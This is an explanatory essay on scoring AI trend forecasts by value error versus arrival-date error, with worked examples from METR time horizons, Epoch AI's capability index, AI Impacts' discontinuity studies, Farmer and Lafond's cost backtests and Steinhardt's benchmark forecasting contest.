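# Value Errors and Arrival-Date Errors in Scoring Forecasts of AI Trends

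## Two ways to measure how far a trend forecast missed

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by plotting its past values against time, drawing a line through them and extending the line beyond the last point. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often use it, and have applied it to scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), to costs, and to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Many predictions of when AI will match people at some kind of work include an extrapolated line. The method assumes that the past pace will continue and doesn't require a theory of what causes progress.

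A scorer can compare the forecast value with the actual value on the target date, or pick a level and count the months between its forecast and actual arrival dates. The two measures can give very different impressions. A forecast of half the true value sounds poor, but if the quantity doubles every four months, the forecast was only four months behind.

Comparing values is more common, and not only in AI. Seibert, Ehret and Zehe (2016), in *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations*, describe magnitude errors as standard practice for judging simulated river flows and say hydrologists rarely consider timing errors. Economists have given more thought to comparing arrival dates. Granger and Jeon (2003), in *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models*, applied this approach to forecasts, and Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series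 Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, made "time distance" a general statistical tool. Time distance is the difference between the times when two series reach a given level of a variable.

### The vertical gap and the horizontal gap

Many quantities in AI grow exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor each year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, this growth makes a straight line. Base 2 is convenient because an increase of 1 in the logarithm is one doubling. The slope of the line is then the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time in years.

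For example, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a slope of about 2.8 doublings a year.

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, and the forecaster may use no data from after it. The lead time is the period from the origin to the target date. Waiting for the target date is slow, so researchers often run a backtest instead. They treat a past date as the forecast origin, fit the line only to earlier data, and score it against what followed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran a backtest on a measure that combines many benchmarks into one capability number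 per model. They extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it came out slightly too low over the next year, during which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had arrived. They said openly that they chose this origin because it was the worst one for their method. Their choice still shows the weak point of any backtest, which is that the person who picks the origin already knows what happened next.

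Now for the definitions. Let $F(t)$ be the forecast line and $A(t)$ the actual one, both in doublings. The value error at a target date $T$ is

$$V = F(T) - A(T).$$

The arrival-date error concerns a milestone, a fixed level $L$. If the forecast line reaches $L$ at date $t_F$ and the actual line reaches it at $t_A$, then

$$D = t_F - t_A,$$

which is positive when the forecast was too late. On a graph with time along the bottom, $V$ is the vertical gap between the two lines and $D$ is the horizontal gap.

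Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour at the forecast origin, and a forecaster expects it to double every four months. The forecast for a year later is three doublings higher, or eight hours. If the frontier is at four hours by then, the value error is +1 doubling.

### Converting one error into the other

A slope is a rise divided by a run. The vertical gap is the rise, the horizontal gap is the run, and so dividing the first by the slope gives the second. The result is a time-equivalent error, a value error restated in months or years:

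$$\text{time-equivalent error} = \frac{V}{\text{slope}} = \text{doublings missed} \times \text{doubling time}.$$

The arrival-date error is $D = -V/\text{slope}$, where $V$ is the value error. A rising forecast line that is too low (negative $V$) reaches every level too late (positive $D$). The same formula holds for a falling quantity, such as a cost, whose slope is negative.

The same factor-of-two miss, one doubling, is worth very different amounts of time depending on the steepness of the trend:

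| Doubling time | Slope (doublings per year) | Growth per year | Time-equivalent error of a factor-of-two miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 8-fold | 4 months |
| 12 months | 1 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 24 months |

The top row is close to the pace that METR measured. Misses of this size are realistic there, since the measurements are uncertain by about as much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over five months at a doubling time of 131 days. A forecaster could therefore miss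 the level of the trend by well over 100% while missing its dates by less than half a year.

An arrival-date error can also be converted into a value error. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compares several models with an earlier METR trend, in which task length doubled every seven months, and puts their arrival one to three months ahead of it. Three months is three sevenths of a doubling, so a model that arrived three months early has a task length about 35% above the trend line at that date. For a model one month early, the difference is about 10%.

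### Which slope to divide by

So far the formula has a single slope. A forecast that missed usually has a different slope from the actual trend, and then it matters which of the two slopes the formula uses. The right choice depends on the milestone.

The first choice of $L$ is the value the quantity actually reached at the target date, $L = A(T)$. Its actual arrival date is $T$ by definition, and its forecast arrival date is when the forecast line reaches $A(T)$. The forecast line covers the gap between $F(T)$ and $A(T)$ at its own slope $f$, so $D = -V/f$ exactly, regardless of the slope of the actual trend.

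The milestone can instead be the value forecast for the target date, $L = F(T)$. This makes $T$ the forecast arrival date, and the unknown is when the actual series reached the milestone. The actual line has slope $a$, so $D = -V/a$. Both results are exact if the relevant line is straight between the two dates.

Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, make a good example. Its Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method of Ho and colleagues on a different numerical scale. The frontier of the index, meaning the best score achieved so far, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. (Index points aren't doublings, but they behave rather like them. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores follow the logarithm of METR's time horizon closely, with an R²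 of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.)

Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 expected the frontier to rise 6 points a year, but it rose 14 points a year from the same starting value. After 12 months, the forecast is 8 points below the frontier, so the value error is −8 points.

- If the milestone is the level actually reached, 14 points up, the forecast line needs 14/6 years to get there, or 28 months. The frontier took 12. The arrival-date error is 16 months, which is 8 points divided by the forecast's 6 a year.
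- If the milestone is the level forecast, 6 points up, the frontier passed it after 6/14 of a year, or about 5 months. The forecast date was 12 months. The arrival-date error is about 7 months, which is 8 points divided by the actual 14 a year.

A miss of 8 points is therefore a delay of either 16 months or 7, depending on which slope we divide by. Both are correct, but they answer different questions. The two delays differ by the ratio of the slopes. This begins to show why two forecasting methods can swap ranks when the score changes, since each method's miss is divided by its own slope.

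When a forecast was too fast, the choice of measure affects how soon it can be scored. Suppose the numbers are swapped, so that the forecaster expected 14 points a year and got 6. After 12 months, the scorer can already calculate that the forecast line crossed the frontier's current level about 7 months ago. But the level forecast for today is still 8 points away. If the frontier keeps gaining 6 points a year, it will reach that level 16 months late, and until then the scorer knows only a minimum for the error. Anyone who scores forecasts early and counts only the milestones that have arrived will leave out some of the worst overpredictions.

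Even the actual slope depends on how much history it covers. METR's doubling time is 196 days if the series starts in 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024, so an error of one doubling converts to anywhere from three to six and a half months. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 of their capability units of one another, and used an average slope of 0.55 units a year to put the leading labs within a year of each other and probably only a few months apart. At that slope, a gap of 0.2 units is 4.4 months. They also found that the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, the same month to which Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index. The same gap would be nearly seven months at the earlier slope and three and a half at the later one. For a gap between current models the later slope is surely better, and in general the slope should come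 from the period that the error spans.

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman proposed a similar way to scale a forecast error, which is to divide it by the average size of the errors that a simple rule makes on the earlier data. Suppose the rule predicts no change from one period to the next. On a series that rises by the same amount each period, the rule always misses by exactly one period's growth, so the scaled error equals the time-equivalent error counted in periods.

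### What a change of scale does to each error

Benchmark scores are percentages, which can reasonably be put on at least three scales: the raw percentage, its logarithm, and the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of problems solved. The log-odds scale stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%, and percentage scores often grow in a roughly straight line on it.

The value error depends heavily on the choice of scale. Suppose one forecaster predicted 50% on a benchmark where the best model got 60%, and another predicted 95% on a benchmark where the best model got 99%. The first forecast missed by 10 percentage points and the second by 4, so the first error is two and a half times as large. In log-odds (with natural logarithms), the errors are 0.41 and 1.65, so the second is four times as large.

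Arrival-date error does not change when scores are converted to another scale, as long as higher scores stay higher. If $g$ is any such transformation, a series reaches the level $L$ at the same moment that its transformed version reaches $g(L)$. For example, the day on which a model first scored 60% is also the day on which the log-odds first reached 0.41. Since $t_F$ and $t_A$ stay the same, so does $D$.

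The logarithm of a time horizon has the same weakness as a percentage, though it looks like a more natural scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted difficulty curve was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. A value error of one doubling is a smaller gap in capability at 10 minutes than at two hours. The dates on which models passed 10 minutes and two hours are the same on Fithian's scale as on METR's.

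This invariance applies only to scoring a forecast that already exists. The choice of scale still affects the forecast itself, because a straight line through raw percentages and a straight line through log-odds will cross 90% on different dates. The conversion formula also requires a scale on which the relevant line is straight. Dividing by a slope on a scale where the trend bends gives a time-equivalent error that differs from the true arrival-date error.

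### A frontier that climbs in steps

Unlike the smooth lines in these examples, the real frontier stays level until a company releases a better model, then jumps. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch's data that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

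A small change in the milestone can move its arrival date by almost a year. GPT-4 scored 126.19 on the index, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.51. A milestone of 126.1 therefore arrived in March 2023 and a milestone of 126.3 in February 2024, although the two milestones differ by far less than the uncertainty in either model's score.

The September 2024 forecast has the same problem when it is scored against real releases instead of a smooth line. OpenAI's o1-mini had just set the frontier at 136.64, and growth of 6 points a year from there gives 142.64 for 12 September 2025. (This is an illustration and not a proper backtest, since Epoch's slope of 6 points a year includes some later models.) By that date GPT-5 had raised the frontier to 150.00, so the value error was −7.4 points, or about six months at the actual slope of 14 points a year. But o1 had already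 passed the forecast level in December 2024 with a score of 142.67, so the arrival-date error was nearly nine months. o1 exceeded that level by just 0.03 points. If the milestone had been a tenth of a point higher, the forecast date would have moved by six days and the actual date by three and a half months, to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, reducing the error to less than six months.

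Value errors also jump when the target date crosses a release. The frontier was at 147.51 on 6 August 2025 and rose to 150.00 the next day with GPT-5. Moving the target date by that one day changes the value error by 2.5 points, which is about two months of progress at 14 points a year. Because releases come about every seven weeks, a difference of a few weeks between two forecasts means little on either score. A scorer can smooth out the jumps by fitting a line through the record-setting models and measuring both errors against it, but the arrival date on that line doesn't correspond to an actual release.

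Converting a score gap into a time gap is also less reliable when progress comes in steps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points in score and four months in time. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year would give almost seven months. The two results differ because neither series is a straight line over such a short period. Where dated records exist, counting the months directly is better than converting.

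The measurements themselves are also coarse. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes one to two weeks or more, METR skips some releases altogether, and readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks as of May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Old readings can also change. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which is 0.63 of a doubling, or nearly three months at the 131-day pace. That change would shift the score of any forecast made before the revision.

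### Years of progress at AI Impacts

AI Impacts was converting gaps in value into gaps in time well before the current interest in AI benchmarks. It wanted to know how often technologies jump ahead of their trends, as a guide to whether AI might do so. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from extrapolation, and measures it by how many years early the progress appeared.

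AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year until a new invention took it to 800. The rise of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In the terms used above, the forecast for today was 610, so the value error is −190 units, and dividing its size by the forecast's slope of 2 gives an arrival-date error of +95 years. The old slope is exact here because the milestone is the value actually reached.

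The measurement then depends on the old slope, which AI Impacts had to use judgement to estimate. The researchers treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They used the average rate between the first and last points of a chosen stretch instead of a line of best fit, and they accepted a new, faster trend only at its third point. They chose 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps and counted 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century.

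Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress, at the previous rate, in the energy released per weight of explosive. That figure reflects both the size of the jump and how slowly the metric had been improving before it. The high-temperature superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ shows how much the rate matters. In 1987 it raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by about 57 kelvin, which was 140 years of progress at the previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. Progress afterwards ran at 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same jump would be ten years of progress.

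The cases from AI are milder. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It found one notable jump of four years, in 2008, which came partly from faster computers in the tests. In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4% of the pictures in a competition where every entrant of the two previous years had got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this at three years of progress if the error rate had been falling in a straight line, four if its logarithm had, and six if its reciprocal had been rising in a straight line. Two years of earlier results were too few to settle which. The estimates differ because the date on which the old trend would have reached AlexNet's error rate depends on how one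 extends the trend. The largest disagreement of this kind concerns the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was exceptionally large for its day. On an exponential trend through Royal Navy warships, it was around 400 years early. AI Impacts also found a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than any exponential, on which the ship was 11 to 13 years early, depending on whether its size is measured by tonnage or displacement.

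## Cost forecasts for 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how far ordinary trend forecasts miss, rather than looking for rare jumps as AI Impacts did. They ran thousands of backtests on the costs of products such as transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer. They scored only the forecast values, but their figures also give the size of a typical date error, which differs much less between technologies than the value error does.

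Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a Santa Fe Institute database. Each series gives the yearly cost of one product, or in a few cases its price. The shortest covers 8 years and the longest, for US milk, covers 79. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. About three quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals. They applied this test to each complete series, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so the results apply to technologies already known to have improved.

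The usual way to extrapolate a falling cost is to fit a straight line to its logarithm. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, and $\mu$ is the drift, meaning the average change per year. The term $n_{t+1}$ is a random shock with a standard deviation of $K$. The drift is the slope of the trend, and it is negative when a cost is falling: a drift of −0.10 is a fall of about 10% a year. (On this scale a doubling is 0.69 and not 1.)

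The two models differ in how a shock affects later costs. If a product is unusually cheap one year, the straight-line model predicts that its cost will return to the trend line. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found the random-walk forecast more accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

For each backtest, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of data and used the average of the five yearly changes as the drift. This average depends only on the first and last of the six values. They then forecast every later year in the series, moved the forecast origin forward a year, and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 had lead times of up to 20 years. Many of these overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To account for this, they ran the same procedure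 on simulated data sets and compared the results.

They used a history of only five changes to get as many forecasts as possible. The errors shrank as they lengthened the history to 16 changes, the longest they tested in the main analysis. This suggests that the trends were fairly stable, since older data would otherwise have been misleading.

### Why value error grows with lead time

A forecast made $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$, where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated drift. The actual value is $y_t + \mu\tau$ plus the shocks of the next $\tau$ years. Subtracting the actual value from the forecast gives the value error:

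$$V = \tau(\hat\mu - \mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}.$$

The error has two sources, a wrong drift and future shocks. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up, and $\tau$ years of them have a variance of $\tau K^2$. The estimated drift is the average of $m$ past changes, so it has a variance of $K^2/m$. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by $\tau$, which multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future shocks come from different years, so we can add the two variances:

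$$\text{typical value error} = K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

"Typical" here means one standard deviation. With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1 times $K$ at one year, 3.2 times at five years, 5.5 times at ten and 10 times at twenty. At short lead times, future shocks contribute more to the error than the mistake in the drift does, and the error grows roughly with the square root of the lead time. The two contribute equally when the lead time is as long as the history. Beyond that, the drift mistake contributes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to the lead time. With 16 past changes instead of five, the typical error at twenty years falls to 6.7 times $K$.

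To test this, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the noise in the five changes used to make the forecast, which let them pool volatile technologies with stable ones. The errors grew with lead time as the formula predicts, but they were too large at every lead time, with squared errors about twice the prediction. Farmer and Lafond suggest that the shocks aren't independent, and that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. After adding one parameter for this, the same for all technologies, they could match the errors across all 20 lead times.

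A value of 0.63 for that parameter matches the forecast errors, but estimates from the individual series average only about 0.25. Farmer and Lafond point out that series this short give poor estimates of it. The parameter may also reflect something else, such as changes in the drift. Either way, real errors are larger than the simple formula gives. For a forecast five years ahead based on five past changes, their corrected formula makes the typical error about 28% larger for a given $K$.

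At long lead times, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. The long-range forecasts therefore tended to give too early a date for costs to reach a given level.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used 51 of the technologies to test a method that predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced. It did only slightly better than extrapolating cost over time, even though they gave it the true future production figures. Production had mostly grown at a steady exponential rate, so knowing it added little to knowing the year.

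### Faster technologies are noisier

Some technologies are much noisier than others. Farmer and Lafond found that $K$ rises with the speed of improvement, and that a straight line describes the relation well:

$$K = 0.02 - 0.76\mu,$$

with an R² of 0.87. Since $\mu$ is negative for an improving technology, a faster fall in cost means a larger $K$. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

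Their paper doesn't go on to the consequence for dates, but it takes only one more step. Dividing a value error by the slope turns it into time, so the typical date error is

$$\frac{K}{|\mu|}\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

The square root is the same for every technology. What differs is $K/|\mu|$, which is the number of years of normal progress that one typical shock adds or takes away. Dividing the fitted line by $|\mu|$ gives

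$$\frac{K}{|\mu|} = 0.76 + \frac{0.02}{|\mu|}.$$

On this line, a technology that improves by 2% a year has a $K$ of about 0.035, and one with a drift of −0.50 has a $K$ of 0.40, which is 11 times as large. $K/|\mu|$ is 1.8 years for the first and 0.8 years for the second, so the faster technology has date errors about half as large despite its greater noise.

A few very fast technologies, such as DNA sequencing and hard disks, strongly influence this straight-line fit. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a line to the logarithms of $K$ and $|\mu|$, which gives the slow technologies more weight. Its R² is lower, at 0.73, but the conclusion holds. Between the same two drifts, $K$ changes by a factor of ten and $K/|\mu|$ by a factor of about 2.5.

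The individual entries in their table scatter around both lines. $K$ runs from about 0.02 to 0.83, roughly a 40-fold range, while $K/|\mu|$ runs from about 0.4 to 4 years, a tenfold range. Without the five most extreme technologies at each end, the ranges shrink to about sevenfold for $K$ and threefold for $K/|\mu|$. About nine technologies in ten have a $K/|\mu|$ between half a year and two years. Among the middle half of the technologies, both quantities vary by only about a factor of two, so the difference in spread appears mainly when we compare slow technologies with fast ones.

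This regularity comes partly from the filter. A technology passed the significance test only if its average improvement was large compared with its noise, which limits $K/|\mu|$ to about three years for an 18-year series. Corn and crude oil, which failed the test, have ratios of around seven or more. The filter doesn't explain why $K$ keeps rising among the fast technologies, all of which would have passed even with much more noise. Date errors can be very large for a trend that is barely distinguishable from flat.

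It's also unclear whether the relation extends to faster trends. METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, which is a drift of about 1.9 a year in natural logarithms. That is more than twice the drift of DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies.

### Transistors and milk

The table below applies the two formulas to five of the technologies, for a forecast five years ahead based on five past changes. The square root is then $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. The drifts and noise levels are Farmer and Lafond's, and the misses are calculated from them.

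| Technology | Drift μ | Noise K | Typical miss in value | Typical miss in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | factor of 14 | 3.1 years |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 1.6 | 4.7 years |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | factor of 1.3 | 13 years |
| US milk | −0.02 | 0.02 | factor of 1.07 | 3.2 years |

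A typical forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.1 for transistors and by about 6% for milk. Transistors improve so quickly that a factor of 2.1 is only a year and a half of progress, while milk takes about three years to improve by 6%. The contrast is most striking for DNA sequencing, where a typical forecast is off by a factor of 14 in value but by only about three years in time, as for milk.

The milk figures are sensitive to rounding. Lafond and colleagues give a drift of −0.020 and noise of 0.023, and using this third decimal place raises milk's misses to 7.5% and 3.6 years. The transistor figures hardly change. Lafond and colleagues also note that the milk series measures performance, not cost. Neither point affects the comparison, nor does the correction for dependent shocks, which increases all the misses by the same factor.

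The times in the table come from dividing by each technology's long-run drift. A forecaster estimates that drift from five changes, and the standard error of the estimate is about half the drift for milk and about a fifth for transistors. A forecast arrival date for milk can therefore be wrong by much more than three years, even when the cost forecast looks excellent.

### The first time a random walk reaches a level

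Dividing by the slope gives the scale of the date error, but not the shape of its distribution. To find the shape, we need to calculate the probability of each possible arrival date. Mazzolo (2023), in *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion*, traces this calculation to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1915.

It is simplest to count progress as upward, so that a falling cost has a positive drift $\mu$. Let the milestone be a distance $a$ above today's level on the logarithmic scale. If the drift and noise are known, and the random walk moves continuously instead of once a year, the time $t$ at which it first reaches the milestone has the density

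$$f(t) = \frac{a}{K\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2K^2t}\right).$$

This is called the inverse Gaussian distribution, a slightly misleading name. *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017) explains that the ordinary Gaussian describes where the random walk is at a fixed time, while the inverse Gaussian describes when it first crosses a fixed position. Value error and arrival-date error differ in the same way.

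The mean arrival time is $a/\mu$, which is when the trend line reaches the milestone, and the variance is $aK^2/\mu^3$. If the line reaches the milestone after $\tau$ years, then $a = \mu\tau$ and the standard deviation is $(K/\mu)\sqrt{\tau}$. This is the value error from future shocks, $K\sqrt{\tau}$, divided by the slope, so the conversion formula gives the correct standard deviation but does not capture the skew.

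Solar modules make a good example. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes up to 2013. They imagined a rival technology that cost a third as much as solar and had no trend, and calculated that solar would become more likely than not to be cheaper after about 11 years, in 2024. If we replace the rival with a fixed target of a third of the 2013 price, then $a$ is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, and the inverse Gaussian gives these arrival times:

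- The single most likely time is about 8 years.
- The median is 10 years, and the mean is 11.
- There is a 10% chance of arrival within 5.7 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 17.5.

The late side of that range is nearly twice as long as the early side because time is distance divided by speed, so a slowdown delays the date more than an equal speedup advances it. If the price falls by 0.15 a year on average instead of 0.10, it reaches the target in 7.3 years, or 3.7 years early. If it falls by 0.05 a year, it takes 22 years, which is 11 years late. The skewness is $3K/(\mu\sqrt{\tau})$, so it is largest for noisy, slow trends and for milestones that are close.

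The median arrival date is earlier than the date when the trend line reaches the target because a milestone counts as reached the first time the series touches it. After 11 years, the price has a 50% chance of being below the target but a 59% chance of having reached it at some point. This matters for a frontier, where later setbacks don't count.

### Why the mean date can be infinite

All of this assumes that the drift is known and positive. With zero drift, a random walk is still certain to reach any level eventually, but the mean and variance of the arrival time are infinite (*Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels*, 2026) because very late arrivals are too common.

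With a drift away from the milestone, the random walk may never arrive. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, give the chance that it ever does, which in the notation used here is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2a|\mu|}{K^2}\right).$$

This feature of the model is useful in medicine, because some patients are cured and never relapse. Nuclear electricity, one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped, rose in cost by 0.13 a year, with noise of 0.22. If those figures held forever, the chance of its cost ever halving would be about 2%. The mean arrival date has to include the 98% chance that the cost never halves, so it is infinite, or undefined if "never" isn't given a date.

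A forecaster never knows the drift exactly, so there is always some probability that it is zero or negative. For solar modules, with 33 past changes, that probability is about 1 in 16,000 if we treat the uncertainty about the drift as Gaussian with a standard error of $K/\sqrt{m}$. Even so, the mean arrival date is infinite. It remains infinite if we leave out the cases that never arrive, because the mean time for a small positive drift is $a/\mu$, which grows so fast as $\mu$ approaches zero that the average over possible drifts diverges. The median barely changes, so a forecaster is better off reporting the median date and a range.

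The problem is more likely to come up in backtests with short histories. For a technology with a $K/|\mu|$ of two years, about one in eight forecasts based on five changes has a drift in the wrong direction, so its line never reaches any lower cost. The forecast's value error is finite, and Farmer and Lafond could average it with the rest, but its arrival-date error for a lower cost is infinite.

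## Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics, 2021 to 2025

Farmer and Lafond already had the outcomes in their database when they made their forecasts. A stricter test is to publish forecasts before the outcomes are known. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up such a test for AI in August 2021. He asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

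The two benchmarks most relevant here are MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and a model has to produce the answer itself. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks measure video recognition (Something Something v2) and recognition of pictures altered to fool the model (adversarial CIFAR-10).

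The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), 60 to 70 people took part, and the contest stayed open until the end of September 2021. They entered probability distributions instead of single numbers. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, split over four yearly questions, or about $20 per person per question.

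The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought at the time that this predicted progress was surprisingly fast.

Forecasters had hardly any trend to extrapolate. One reader of Steinhardt's post could recall only two earlier results on MATH, from OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. The reader suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after their introduction, such as LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

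These were the results in June 2022, with the log-odds calculated from Steinhardt's percentages:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Value error in points | Value error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | −1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 | −0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 | −0.12 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 | +0.18 |

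The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were just bad at forecasting, since the prizes were small and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that did not face this limit. The MATH score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, four years after the result.

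### MATH and MMLU scored by date

Steinhardt scored only the values, but we can use his figures to calculate an arrival-date error for MATH, with 50% as the milestone. The forecast line was at 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, so it crossed 50% in late May 2025, whether we interpolate in percentages or log-odds. The actual date was 30 June 2022, so the arrival-date error is +2.9 years. The conversion formula gives the same result, since the forecast line rose by an average of 0.67 a year in log-odds, and 1.94 divided by 0.67 is 2.9.

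The value error was due in large part to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, and Google published that result on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited until 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly 6 points too high, and forecasters would have appeared to slightly overestimate progress in mathematics, but the arrival-date error for 50% would have changed by only one day.

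With a jump like this, the arrival-date error depends on which level the scorer picks as the milestone. A single release passed every level between 7% and 50% on 30 June 2022. The forecasters had predicted exactly that date for 12.7%, but their dates were a year late for 21%, two years late for 31% and 2.9 years late for 50%.

For MMLU, the milestone can be the 67.5% that the best model reached. The record was 44% in August 2021, so the forecasters expected a rise of 0.53 in log-odds over about ten and a half months. At that pace, the record would have reached 67.5% in March 2023, about nine months after June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla reached it in March 2022, so the forecast was about a year late, or later still if the forecasters expected progress to slow after the first year. The miss on MATH was 3.6 times as large as the miss on MMLU in percentage points, 4.4 times as large in log-odds,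 and about three times as large in years.

### The later rounds

By June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The original forecast for that date was 21%, so the value error had grown from 38 points to 49. The arrival-date error had hardly grown. If we extend the forecast line beyond 2025 at its average pace, it reaches 69.6% in the summer of 2026, a little over three years after the actual date.

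The 2025 forecast of 52% was also far too low. By then, leading models scored above 97% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the benchmark. The error of about 45 points was slightly smaller than in 2023 because scores were approaching the 100% maximum, but in log-odds the error grew from 2.2 to 3.5.

Forecasters could also make new predictions each year, and many of those did better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several sets of them. He had entered his own in July 2022, and the results for June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He judged the forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, to be slightly better than his. Hypermind's new forecast for MATH also held up.

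Hypermind's new forecast for MMLU, made in July 2022, underestimated progress. Its median for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt said at the time that this looked too low, because combining two existing models would give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023.

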